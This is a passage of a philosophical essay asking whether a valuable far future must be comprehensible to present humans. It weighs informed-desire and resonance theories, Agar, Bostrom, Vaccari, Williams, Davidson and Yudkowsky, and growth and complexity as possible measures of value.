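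*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) notes that Eden Lin sees no need for idealisation in a theory of welfare. Lin looks instead at what a person wants in the situation where she has the thing. For example, a man who has never tasted pineapple may not want it now, but he would want it if he were eating it. On this approach, the practitioners' own desires can settle whether X is good for them, and nobody else needs to be well informed about it.

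### Whether one mind could compare the lives

In full-information theories, one version of the informed-desire approach, what is good for you depends on what you would want if you knew everything relevant about the lives open to you. Sobel traces these theories back to Mill's competent judges. Henry Sidgwick later described a person with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get what she wanted. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart because, without such a forecast, she doesn't know how unhappy they would be together.

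Sobel himself had argued in 1994, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, that this approach is unworkable. One of his examples is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you might have had, you would need to know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone, and you could no longer find that out after experiencing a few of them.

*Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that sets out the logic of Sobel's paper, distinguishes three kinds of judge we might appoint to evaluate different lives. A judge who had only read about the lives might miss something that only experience reveals. If she lived them one after another, the earlier lives would affect her experience of the later ones. She could forget each life before starting the next, but then her verdicts at different stages might conflict, and it is unclear which should prevail.

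The number of possible lives is also a problem. Suppose a life contained only 30 important choices with two options each. There would be 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, possible lives, and a judge who spent 80 years on each would need about 86 billion years, roughly six times the age of the universe. The figure of 30 is invented and probably far too low.

Don Loeb made a related complaint that it would take lifetimes to learn enough. But to decide whether X is better than what we have, a judge needs to know only two lives well, one with Bach and friendship at its centre and one with X. The order in which the judge lived them would still matter. Bach might sound thin after X even if his music is just as good, the way orange juice tastes sour after chocolate.

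Medical researchers face a similar problem when they give patients two drugs in turn. They often give half the patients drug A first and the other half drug B first, and check whether the same drug does better in both groups. We could imagine the same trial with two copies of you, one living with Bach and then with X, and the other living with X first. If both copies preferred X, the order alone could not explain it. The trial wouldn't help with first kisses, where having one experience rules out the other, but it would help with goods that a person can go back to, as the practitioners apparently can with Bach.

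*Against utilitarianism* also replies that Sobel's argument demands a judge who never makes a mistake. No method of judging anything meets this standard, whether the subject is lives or ice cream. A commenter on the post compares a woman who spends a day reading a good book with a man who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, and easily judges whose day is better. Another commenter suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would choose one life and some the other, neither life has to be better for her. On this view, "better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does.

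These replies seem strong enough to defend comparisons between lives that one person could lead. Sobel, who did as much as anyone to raise the problem, still wrote in 2009 that informed-desire theories were the most plausible accounts of well-being available. But even if the replies succeed, there may be no answer to whether X is better than Bach for us.

### Whether the better-informed self still speaks for us

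Connie Rosati raised a deeper problem, which more time and memory would not solve. How a person understands a fact depends on her temperament and abilities. You may have to be restless and fond of danger to know the appeal of high-stakes poker as a gambler knows it, and patient and devout to know the appeal of a convent as a contented nun does. It is hard to see how one person could be all of these at once. Someone who managed it would be so unlike you that you could reasonably ask why her preferences should decide what is good for you.

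The problem is much worse with X, because the self who understood it might differ from us more than a nun differs from a gambler. If that self told us that X is wonderful, we might wonder whether this was our own considered judgement or a stranger's.

Perfectly accurate first-hand knowledge of an experience can even make someone a worse adviser. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* is a forum post about whether an AI could work out what a person would want on reflection. In the discussion under it, a commenter says that if he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was an excellent idea. He doesn't want anyone to treat this as a reason to give him heroin, and concludes that an ideal adviser should know about the addict's craving without coming to share it.

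Sobel also worried about the opposite distortion. A self who had known perfection might look back at an ordinary life and decide that the person living it would be better off dead. The same commenter suspects that this happens because losses typically feel about 2 to 2.5 times as strong as gains of the same size. Suppose your life now rates 50 out of 100 and a life of X rates 90. Moving up would gain you 40 points, but once you were at 90, moving back down would feel as bad as losing 80 to 100. An adviser who corrected for this would count 40 points in both directions. Another commenter adds that the obvious advice would be to raise the ordinary person to the adviser's level rather than let her die.

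The best answer to Rosati begins with a refinement by the philosopher Peter Railton. He asks what your better-informed self would want you to want if she were about to be in your position, rather than what she would want for herself. A retired climber who has lost all desire to climb can still tell a beginner which mountain to try. So the adviser can be very different from the person she advises, as long as she knows him and still cares about what matters to him.

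Rosati can reply that we need some assurance that the adviser still cares. We could try to provide it by letting the adviser develop gradually, and counting a change only if the person before the change would approve it with a clear head. A chain of approvals would then connect us to the self who understands X. Most people already trust themselves to change in this way over a year or two, when they take up an instrument or go to university.

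Over a million years, the chain might gradually stop representing what we care about. Suppose that after each change, the new self still represents 99 per cent of what the previous self cared about, and that these losses compound. After 100 changes, the latest self represents about 37 per cent of what the first one cared about, and after 1,000 changes, less than 0.01 per cent. So even if every self approves of the next change, the final adviser isn't guaranteed to represent us. These figures are invented, and nothing need be lost if the changes only add new concerns to the old ones.

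The post about reflection considers having possible versions of a person, each developed in a different way, vote as a parliament on what would be best for her, so that no single path of growth settles the matter. A commenter objects that nobody thinks a parliament of different humans has the final say on whose well-being matters most, so it is unclear why a parliament of possible selves should have the final say on one person's good.

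If we could come to understand X through growth that kept our present concerns in place, Lewis's theory and its relatives can count it as good for us even though it is opaque to us now. If only a mind with quite different concerns could understand it, these theories give us no ground for calling it good for us. They therefore entail a lax requirement that what is good for us be comprehensible after growth that leaves us recognisably the same valuers. X could fail this requirement and still be good for its practitioners, who already understand it.

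### Engaging the people who live it

A retired teacher might inherit a magnificent stamp collection. She doesn't care about stamps, and learning more about them wouldn't change that. If a friend insisted that just owning the collection made her life much better, most people would think he was describing his own idea of a good life, not hers.

Railton gave the standard statement of the thought behind this reaction in 1986, when he argued that whatever is valuable in itself for a person must be linked to something that could appeal to that person if he were thinking rationally and knew the facts. Philosophers call this the resonance condition. Sobel points out that, on Railton's view, the person needn't already want the thing, as long as he would be drawn to it if he understood it better. This is why parents can sensibly tell a child to try a food because she might like it.

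The condition says that what is good for someone must be able to attract that person, so X must be able to engage its practitioners. Whether it engages us is no more relevant than whether the stamps appeal to the teacher's friend. X seems to pass easily, since its practitioners would give up everything else first, and nobody has forced or deceived them. It could still fail if their devotion would disappear once they thought about it clearly.

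A future that we understand perfectly could fail the condition too. Suppose that admirers of human culture designed their descendants to spend their days playing string quartets and having long dinners with friends. A visitor from our time would feel at home. But if the descendants found this life tedious, and still would after any amount of reflection, it would not be good for them. So choosing a future mainly because it makes sense to us might lead us to one that is not good for the people in it.

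Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the condition, but it has supporters on several sides of the debate about well-being. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, argues that in its basic form it should bind every theory of well-being, whether based on pleasure, desire or a list of goods. People often use it against theories that say some things are good for us whatever our attitudes. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, replies that defenders of such theories can accept a resonance condition, and that every theory must allow people to be alienated from their own good to some extent. For example, a woman with severe depression may see no point in her friends, but most of us would say that they are still good for her. The same might be true of X for a practitioner whom it left cold during a bleak year.

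On this view, resonance is necessary for a good life but need not be sufficient. A universe of paperclips would engage the paperclipper completely, yet that may not make its life good. The condition also applies only to whether X makes its practitioners' lives go well, not to whether X makes the world better. Railton doubted that every kind of value judgement must resonate with the people to whom it applies.

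Bernard Williams held that a consideration is a reason for a person only if it could motivate her after sound deliberation. Someone could use this view to argue similarly for the practical reading, claiming that perhaps we have no reason to bring about X if nothing about it could ever move us. But the flourishing of X's practitioners might move us, if we had good evidence of it. A mother who can't follow her daughter's mathematics may work two jobs to pay for the degree, because she cares about her daughter and can see that mathematics makes her happy. She understands her daughter's flourishing well enough to be moved by it, even though she doesn't understand the theorems.

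### X under five theories

*Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, names hedonism, desire theories and the objective list as the three canonical accounts of well-being. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for us in itself and only pain is bad. X could be enormously pleasant, perhaps in ways no human has felt, but a hedonist must say that what makes it good is pleasure, which we already know about. She would therefore deny that new capacities can open up new final goods, except in the sense of new varieties of pleasure. She should also check whether the practitioners enjoy X at all, because people are sometimes devoted to things that give them little pleasure, such as a long war of independence.

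On a simple desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This makes X good for its practitioners almost by definition. The theory also makes paperclips good for the paperclipper, which is one reason some desire theorists count only well-informed desires, or only the desires of beings who can experience something.

Objective-list theories say that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for us whether or not we want them. Whether X is good then depends on what is on the list and how we interpret it. X might count as a kind of achievement, or it might be a separate item that no philosopher has thought of. Some objective-list theorists derive their lists from human nature, but X's practitioners may no longer share that nature, so the list for them might be different.

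The constitutive reading needs a narrower theory than any of these, one on which things are good only relative to the attitudes humans have now. Nicholas Agar's related species-relativism holds that members of one species may rightly value things that lack value for another, but it ties value to a species, not a date. A theory tied to the present has odd results. Religious toleration would have been an evil by the standards of 1500, and our merchant would have been right to call it one. People today call it good, but on this theory they wouldn't be disagreeing with him, because each judgement would be relative to its own time.

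Even this theory doesn't quite imply the requirement. Many people now want their distant descendants to be free, healthy and absorbed in something those descendants find worthwhile. They can want this without knowing what that something is, just as a couple can hope their baby will find work she loves without choosing the work. If such general attitudes count, X may be good relative to present attitudes after all. To get the constitutive reading, a theorist would have to count only attitudes towards goods we can already describe in some detail, and would need to defend that restriction.

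| Theory | Verdict on X | Reason | Who has to understand X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good for the practitioners to the extent that they enjoy it | Pleasure is the only final good, and X may produce a great deal of it | Nobody |
| Desire theories | Good for the practitioners | They want it for its own sake more than anything else | Nobody on simple versions; the practitioners on versions that count only informed desires |
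| Objective-list theories | Undecided | X is good if it falls under an item on the correct list, and that item may be one nobody has thought of | Nobody, unless the list itself requires understanding |
| Lewis's theory | Good for us if we would want to want it on full acquaintance | Our present dispositions may favour X although we cannot yet imagine it | Us, after growth that leaves those dispositions in place |
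| A theory relative to present human attitudes | Not good under the description "X", but possibly good as something our descendants find worthwhile | Nobody now has a favourable attitude to X itself, but many people care how their descendants fare | Us, now, if only attitudes to goods we can describe count |

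## Arguments that a good future must connect with human concerns

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against radical enhancement, which means raising human abilities far beyond what is currently possible. He uses species-relativism, his view that value can depend on the valuer's species, to make this argument.

*The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post on the opening chapters of Agar's book, reconstructs his reasoning. Humans should promote what humans value. Radical enhancement may create non-human beings whose experiences and ways of living may lack value for us, so we should not pursue it. The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because almost any policy may turn out badly. Agar therefore adds a precautionary principle that requires defenders of radical enhancement to show that the bad outcomes won't happen. The post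 replies that such a principle gives little guidance until someone specifies what counts as damage, how strong the evidence for it must be and what we should do about it. A supporter of enhancement could also appeal to precaution, by arguing that unenhanced humans may be unable to cope with some future disaster.

Another question in the post is why we shouldn't adopt the posthuman perspective, from which posthuman lives would be valuable. Agar answers that the boundary between two species is more likely to matter morally than the boundary between two cultures. In a reply to Bostrom, he gives the example of posthumans with a keen sense of smell, who might take a refined pleasure in dog excrement. He argues that this gives us no reason to alter our children so that they enjoy it too.

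We can understand this pleasure well enough by imagining that we like a smell we dislike. Under species-relativism, a future that makes perfect sense to us can therefore fail to count as good, and one that doesn't make sense to us could count as good if humans would properly value it. The view comes closest to the practical reading of the comprehensibility requirement, since it allows that X might be good for its practitioners.

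### Two ways to measure an enhancement

Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), distinguishes two standards for judging an enhancement. The objective ideal, as he calls it, is to judge an enhancement by how much it increases a capacity. The anthropocentric ideal is to judge it by its worth by human standards, so a larger increase may be worth less than a smaller one. Suppose a woman runs with friends every Sunday. A treatment that made her slightly faster might add to her enjoyment. New legs that let her run like a cheetah would be a far greater objective gain, but she could no longer run with her friends and might not find running much of a challenge.

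Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, agrees with Agar that no values have authority over us regardless of what we care about. But he doubts that humans share a set of values detailed enough to settle the matter. People everywhere tend to love their children and want their societies to survive, but beyond that they disagree a great deal. Some also resent human limits, so human values need not include remaining human.

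Blackford also argues that the species boundary adds little to Agar's case. Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to reproduction. Blackford replies that people who didn't age might prefer to marry one another, much as rich people in Hollywood do, without becoming a separate species. Agar's main worries about very long lives are that people would become terrified of death and lose their attachment to those they now love. These would be good reasons for caution even if everyone remained human.

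This leaves a more modest claim, that some improvements would take away more of what we care about than they gave us. Some surely would, but this has to be shown for each one. The runner with the cheetah's legs loses her friends' company, whereas people who practise X can still listen to Bach.

### Starting from what people already prize

Bostrom argues for becoming posthuman by starting with capacities that people already value and asking why they should stop being valuable at the present human limit. People spend a great deal on staying healthy and educating their children. Those who are best at something tend to be at least as keen to improve as everyone else. A gifted musician usually practises more than someone with no ear for music, and Bostrom suspects that this would be true even if she were alone in a cell and nobody could reward her. It would be odd if every gain up to the level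 of the best living musician were worth having and the next one were worthless.

He admits that the point about gifted people rests on anecdote and personal observation. He has better evidence about long life. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But when asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64 per cent said yes. The second question may have seemed more like a real choice. In another study, researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 whether they would exchange their remaining time for a shorter life in excellent health, and about 41 per cent would not give up any time.

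Bostrom also thinks there may be valuable emotions that no human brain can produce. He compares us to a child who can't see why adults make so much fuss about romantic love.

Someone sympathetic to Agar might answer that what is good for a creature depends on its way of life. A clover would not benefit from becoming a rhododendron, even if gardeners pay more for rhododendrons. Bostrom replies that a plant has interests only in the sense that a squeaky wheel "needs" oil, whereas a person can take an interest in becoming something else. Our present needs don't count against such a change either. For example, needing sleep now is no reason to refuse to become someone who never needs it.

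Bostrom does not claim to have proved his conclusion. His argument is most convincing for improvements such as a longer healthy life or a better memory, where we want more of something we already have. X isn't more of anything we have, so its defender would have to show that many steps of this kind could eventually lead to it.

### Whether small steps carry endorsement to the end

Bostrom describes the kind of transformation most likely to leave a person's identity intact. It would happen gradually, and she would choose each step freely and competently. She would gain new capacities without losing her old ones, which she would still use from time to time. She would keep many of her relationships, and the changes would fit the story she tells about her life.

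The process might have to go a long way. Bostrom has compared the intelligence gap between a superintelligent AI and a human to that between a human and a beetle or a worm. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, applies the comparison to posthumans and worries that they might not regard us as persons. Each person in the process could approve of the next step, and the last might still not care whether the first lived or died.

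The chain of better-informed selves had the same weakness. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the problem with a story about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. But he might take a pill that made him 1 per cent less opposed to murder if he were paid a million dollars, which he could give to charity. The slightly less peaceful Gandhi would find a second pill easier to accept, and so on. Each version of him approves of the next, but the original would be horrified by the last.

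Gandhi takes the pills for the money, whereas Bostrom's steps are supposed to be attractive in themselves. This makes Bostrom's steps safer, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. Someone might welcome each small increase in her ability to concentrate and end up with no attention left for her family, which she would never have chosen at the start.

Requiring the first person in the chain to approve of the last would be too strict. Many seven-year-olds would be dismayed to learn that they will one day prefer conversation to climbing trees, and we don't think this is a reason to stop them growing up. So a change can be good without the approval of the person who starts it, and even approval from everyone along the way doesn't guarantee that it is good.

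A chain of approvals can still provide evidence if the people in it lose little along the way, because they could then act as Mill's competent judges of both the old life and the new. Agar doubts they would lose so little. He objects to Bostrom's use of Lewis's theory of value, arguing that becoming posthuman may remove values we have as well as add new ones.

Blackford recommends approaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock and decide whether to continue. He explains why using the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. Someone training to be a doctor has an aspiration, since she has met doctors and has some idea of how the job will change her, whereas a young American who goes to Europe to find herself is having an adventure. Radical enhancement is still an adventure, and a risky one, because nobody has done it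 before. If people took it in stages, each generation would have the previous one as a guide. But the people taking stock would already have changed, so they would also need some record of what their predecessors cared about and a reason to take it seriously.

### Whether an unknown goal can give us a reason

Vaccari argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that anyone who recommends a posthuman future as better than ours must give reasons that we can understand and assess. This requires some continuity between our values and those of posthumans. A person who has never tried kite-surfing can still have such reasons to take it up, since she may know that it is fairly safe, that she enjoys taking risks and that she likes the feeling of flying. Vaccari thinks the case for becoming posthuman lacks reasons of this kind.

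Vaccari thinks that nobody can provide this for a distant posthuman future. Such a future would result from countless choices by people whose values differ and would change with their circumstances. Someone who agrees to it doesn't know what she is agreeing to. In his view, an unknown "by definition cannot be a reason". He cites Agar's remark that Bostrom resembles someone willing to buy a house without seeing it.

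Knowing which capacities posthumans would have might not help much either, because a capacity may do its owner no good or do other people a great deal of harm. Vaccari imagines that his parents engineered him to be a mathematical genius, but he would rather drink beer and watch soap operas. He also takes up the example of Cynthia, an imaginary woman with a rare gift for understanding other people's feelings, who could have been an excellent social worker but instead sells retired people properties that don't exist.

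His argument supports the practical reading, since it concerns what could give us a reason to act. It also somewhat supports the evidential reading, because he says we would have no grounds for claiming that an unimaginable future would be better than ours. It doesn't support the constitutive reading at all, because an unintelligible future might still be excellent. Nor does it help opponents of enhancement. Vaccari points out that if an unknown future can't be a reason for enhancement, an "appalling" unknown future can't be a reason against it.

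The weak point of the argument is that "unknown" can mean unknown in detail or unknown in every respect. Someone who leaves money to a university for the next 200 years can't know what it will teach at the end of that time, and may lack the concepts to describe some of the subjects. She still has a reason to make the gift, because she knows what universities are for and how they have chosen new subjects in the past. We might have a similar reason to support X if we knew enough about its practitioners and how they came to take it up.

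Bostrom gives another reply through a story about a tribe that has always lived in a deep valley. A sage climbs the ridge, reports seeing plains, lakes, forests and the sea, and suggests that such a large area probably contains enormously valuable resources. Bostrom argues that the range of possible posthuman lives is likewise much larger than the range of human ones, so it would be surprising if humans already had access to all the best lives.

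But the sage has seen the land, and the villagers know what lakes and forests are good for, whereas nobody has seen X. A larger range of possible lives also includes more terrible ones. The size of the range is a reason to explore it, but not to settle in a part we know nothing about.

We can have a reason to explore a completely unknown way of life even if we have no reason to settle on it. Suppose a life of X is equally likely to be 100 points better or 100 points worse than ours. If we had to commit to it for ever, the expected gain would be zero. If we could try it briefly, losing 5 points in the process, and give it up if it was worse, the expected gain would be 0.5 × 100 − 5, or 45 points. But if trying X made everyone want to continue, whatever it was like, the trial wouldn't protect us from a worse life, and we would expect to lose 5 points.

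### The human point of view

Agar and Vaccari both start from what humans value, so someone might accuse them of bias in favour of their own species. The English philosopher Bernard Williams defends this bias in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published posthumously in 2006. He argues that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. People who call us insignificant make the same mistake as those who once placed us at the centre of creation, since both assume a cosmic scale of importance. When we value anything, including the lives of other animals, we do so as humans, and there is no higher authority that could overrule us.

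Williams imagines that wise and fair-minded aliens arrive on Earth, study our history, and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some humans might find the aliens' arguments convincing and offer to help. Williams thinks the right question to ask these people is which side they are on.

Some writers do appeal to a cosmic standpoint. Blackford discusses Ted Chu's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014), which urges humanity to create "cosmic beings" that would continue evolution on the scale of the universe. Chu thinks human peace and happiness are worthwhile goals only if they serve this purpose. Blackford asks why anyone should accept a duty to create such beings, since it doesn't come from any law or moral system, or from anything most people want. He concludes that neither reason nor morality requires us to adopt a programme whose full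 meaning is beyond human understanding. His conclusion is weaker than the practical reading, because he doesn't deny that Chu's vision might inspire some people and give them a reason of their own to pursue it.

The philosopher Peter Singer objects to Williams's question, "Which side are you on?" People ask it during wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to make doubt look like treason. Singer thinks we should side with whoever is doing what is right, even against our own group.

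Williams can reply that our ideas of what is right are human ideas too. But then a human who sided with the aliens would also be judging from a human point of view, and Williams would need another reason to call her judgement mistaken. An attitude-independent theory like Moore's conflicts with an earlier step in his argument, because on that theory things can be good without being good from anybody's point of view.

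Even if all valuing is human valuing, it doesn't have to be about humans, or about things humans can understand. Williams accepted much of this in an earlier essay on the environment, where he argued that our reasons for protecting nature must make sense in terms of human values, but that these values can include a concern for things that do nothing for us. Human values can also include a concern for the flourishing of X's practitioners, so his argument doesn't show that X itself must make sense to us.

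We also need to ask why our concern should stop at our species. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* proposes valuing other minds by their similarity to ours, which would make the boundary more flexible. But the poster, who measures similarity from his own mind, admits that this would mean regarding someone in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than a fellow American. He is very reluctant to accept this, and hopes that humans are similar enough for it to make little practical difference. Most people would take this implication as a sign that similarity is the wrong measure.

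### Whether we could tell that they value anything

The arguments so far assume that X's practitioners value X. The philosopher Donald Davidson gives us a reason to question this in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argues that for people to have a set of concepts entirely different from ours would mean that we couldn't translate any of their language. He then asks what would show that it was a language at all, rather than noise like the sound of wind in the trees.

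Davidson bases this claim on how interpretation works. An interpreter who arrives among strangers knows neither what they believe nor what their words mean, and she needs each to work out the other. She can make progress only by assuming that they are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Davidson later extended the argument to desires. If a man walks to a tap and fills a glass, we take him to want water, because we know what water is good for. If we could make no sense of anything he seemed to want, we would have no grounds for saying that he wanted anything.

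Suppose, then, that we could interpret nothing that the members of some far-future civilisation did. We could see movement and perhaps great complexity, but we would have no reason to say that they valued their activities. Someone who accepted Davidson's argument might conclude that such a civilisation could not have values at all. This would be a version of the constitutive reading, though a very lax one, since it would exclude only futures in which the inhabitants' conduct could never make any sense to us.

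Davidson considers an objection that resembles the chain of small steps. We might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian into Saturnian, although nobody could translate Plutonian directly into English. With enough links, the last language could be completely alien to us, and we would know it was a language because our neighbours told us so. Davidson replies by asking how we would know that they were telling us this. If a Saturnian seemed to say that he was translating something we couldn't recognise as speech, we might wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly.

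This seems too quick, because if we had talked to Saturnians for a century and found them reliable about everything else, we would probably believe them about Pluto. Thomas Nagel offers another reply in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagines people whose minds never develop beyond the level of a nine-year-old. They could talk to one another but could not understand some of what we know, such as general relativity. A philosopher among them might wrongly conclude from Davidson's argument that nobody could have concepts his people cannot understand.

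We also need to distinguish what nobody can translate yet from what nobody could ever translate. Scholars could not read Egyptian hieroglyphs for well over a thousand years, until Jean-François Champollion deciphered them in the 1820s. Few people doubted in the meantime that the hieroglyphs meant something. The Egyptians had left tombs, tools and pictures of people eating and working, which made it obvious that they were people with purposes.

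X's practitioners give us similar clues. They listen to Bach, make choices, and would give up everything else before X. We can therefore interpret them well enough to say that they value X, even though we can't say what they value about it. Davidson's argument requires us to understand something about the beings whose lives we are judging, but not their highest good.

### What a good future has to inherit

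The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim about our connection with the future in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it are based in detail on human morals and also on our "metamorals", by which he seems to mean the standards we use to revise our morals.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind that shared all our values except the desire not to do the same thing over and over might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. He thinks that the human need for novelty is a peculiar product of our evolution, and that other intelligent beings might not see such repetition as pointless. In his view, most minds would explore only as much as was useful. A person who chose restaurants this way would try ten of them, pick the best and eat there every night for the rest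 of her life.

Yudkowsky gives two more examples of how losing a single value could ruin a future. One mind enjoys the feelings of making a discovery, falling in love and helping a friend, but doesn't care whether any of these things has really happened. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether this second kind of mind is possible.

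Even so, he does not think a good future must be comprehensible to us. He says that if things go well, the galaxy will be full of strange beings who pursue "incomprehensible objectives" and whose life stories he could never understand. He fears a future that we would understand completely and find worthless, such as a universe of paperclips. In a 2022 post, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares, writes that he too would welcome strange descendants and that a future shaped by aliens might also be good.

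So a good future need not inherit our activities, bodies or concepts. Yudkowsky ends by listing a few features that he expects most readers to want in any civilisation. The table lists each feature, what could go wrong without it, and whether a visitor could find it among X's practitioners without understanding X.

| What must continue | What could happen without it | Could a visitor check? |
|---|---|---|
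| Consciousness | Discoveries that nobody experiences | Only with a better theory of consciousness than we have |
| Enjoyment | Busy lives that nobody likes living | To some extent, from behaviour and brain activity |
| Variety | One excellent experience repeated for ever | Yes, if she could tell one part of X from another |
| Contact with something beyond one's own feelings | A feeling of discovery without any discovery | Hardly, because she would have to know what X was about |
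| Learning, discovery and free choice | A way of life that nobody can question or leave | To some extent, by seeing whether people change their minds and can give up X |

The visitor could therefore learn a lot about whether X was worthwhile without understanding its main point. But she could also make mistakes, because the words in the first column are vague. A mind that spent eternity contemplating the digits of pi would never run out of digits or fall into a repeating cycle, but this is not the variety most people want. Yudkowsky says that such short words stand for a lot of unstated detail, so he thinks a rough copy of human values would not be enough.

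He may exaggerate how fragile value is. If a thousand people each enjoyed the same wonderful evening, few of us would say 999 of the evenings were worthless. It is not obvious why they would become worthless if one person had all of them, particularly if she enjoyed each as much as the first. A hedonist would say nothing was lost. Blackford cites the philosopher Richard Momeyer, who argues that repetition need not be boring because some desires, such as those for food and sex, keep renewing themselves. A future without any desire for novelty might be much worse than it could have been but still contain a great deal of value.

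"Inherit" may also be the wrong word. Aliens would inherit nothing from us, so if they could create a good future, they would only need to have developed similar concerns independently. Two species that both evolved in groups might each come to care about friendship, much as birds and bats each evolved wings. Our own descendants, however, would most likely get such concerns from us.

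## Growth, complexity and diversity as measures of a good future

Yudkowsky's list relies on words such as "discovery" and "enjoyment", which a visitor would struggle to apply to X. Quantities look easier to apply, since someone with no idea what X was could still estimate how much energy its practitioners used, how intricate their works were and how many different ways of life they had. If one of these quantities reliably correlated with goodness, we could have grounds for calling a future good without understanding what was good in it. The evidential reading of the comprehensibility requirement would then be false. Quantities also seem impartial, because the result doesn't depend on the measurer's tastes.

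### Growth

The economist Robin Hanson pictures human progress as a ladder up the side of a tall building. Each floor stands for a tenfold increase in capability, by which he means the ability to support a larger population and, more recently, a larger economy. Each floor has ten steps, so each step multiplies capability by about 1.26. Hanson roughly estimates that humanity has climbed 87 steps since it numbered perhaps a thousand people two million years ago.

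| Way of life | Steps climbed | Time per step | Increase in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 36 | 50,000 years | About 4,000-fold |
| Farming | 23 | 300 years | About 200-fold |
| Industry | 28 | 5 years | About 630-fold |
| All three | 87 | | About 500 million-fold |

Few things we value, if any, have grown 500 million-fold. The population has come closest, rising about 8 million-fold to 8 billion. Someone who thinks every happy life adds the same amount of value could therefore say that value has grown enormously. The remaining factor of about 60 mostly reflects how much more each person produces. But nobody has 60 times as many close friends as a forager had, or enjoys a meal 60 times as much, and the share of children who survive to adulthood has only about doubled. Some evils have grown faster. For most of this period of growth, farmers killed no chickens, and they now kill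 more than 70 billion a year.

Hanson notes that not all change has been positive, and he doesn't claim that capability is the same as goodness. He suspects that our foraging and farming ancestors would dislike some of what we have become, but thinks they would probably be proud of us overall.

He puts the top of the building at about the 45th floor, where software copies of human brains would fill the observable universe. At the industrial pace of five years a step, the remaining 360 steps would take only 1,800 years. Nothing can cross the observable universe in that time, so growth has to slow long before the top.

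Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, work out how soon economic growth must slow. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 100,000 years, it would become 10<sup>860</sup> times larger. In that time, light can only just cross the Milky Way. Even if people instantly turned all the matter in the galaxy into about 4 × 10<sup>40</sup> human beings, each producing 10<sup>100</sup> dollars' worth of goods every year, growth over the whole period would average only about 0.3 per cent a year. In the longer run, a civilisation spreading at the speed of light can gain matter no faster than the cube of the time elapsed, and growth at any fixed percentage eventually exceeds that rate. The accelerating expansion of the universe also puts everything beyond a certain distance permanently out of reach.

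Sandberg and Manheim conclude that value of every kind has an upper limit, because a finite region can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. In any ranking of those states, the best is a finite number of places above the worst. Finite values can represent even the choices of someone who thinks one good infinitely better than another. Suppose she would never trade a banana for any number of blueberries. The Milky Way contains enough matter for about 3 × 10<sup>45</sup> blueberries, so she would make the same choices if she valued a banana at one blueberry more than that. Sandberg and Manheim admit that the argument depends on current physics being broadly right, and that even a small chance of infinite value could overwhelm any calculation of expected value.

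The limit restricts how much value there can be, but not what that value consists of. Sandberg and Manheim think that the physical bounds leave room for value far beyond what humans imagine, which might include X. But the limit makes growth a poor measure of how good a distant future is. A civilisation that lasts for a million years must spend nearly all of them growing very slowly or not at all. If X's practitioners reached their limits 990,000 years ago, their growth rate has been about zero ever since, however well or badly they have lived.

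Total size is also an unreliable measure, because a large economy can be worthless. Sandberg and Manheim make a minimum estimate of what the galaxy could be worth by imagining it converted into plutonium. The plutonium would be worth about 1.5 × 10<sup>49</sup> dollars at 2007 prices, but converting the whole galaxy would leave nobody to buy it.

Sandberg also doubts that a future's value grows in proportion to its size. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023), he imagines telling people that the future will contain 10<sup>100</sup> people and then correcting the figure to 10<sup>90</sup>. Few would react as if the future had become ten billion times less valuable. He suggests that this is partly because we can't grasp such numbers, but also because the value of some things may level off. For example,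 one golden pyramid is probably more than enough for anyone. He is less sure that the value of happy lives levels off, so how much an increase matters would depend on what is increasing.

### Complexity

Complexity might work as a measure where size fails, because a city is more complex than a lump of plutonium. Mathematicians have a precise measure of it called Kolmogorov complexity. If we describe an object as a string of 0s and 1s, its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints that string. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short program can print "0" a million times.

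Random noise scores highest on this measure. If we toss a coin a million times, there is almost certainly no pattern for a program to exploit, so the program has to contain nearly the whole list of results. Exceptions are rare because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Of the strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A recording of pure static is therefore more complex than one of a Bach suite, which audio software can shrink considerably without losing any of the sound, while it can hardly shrink the static.

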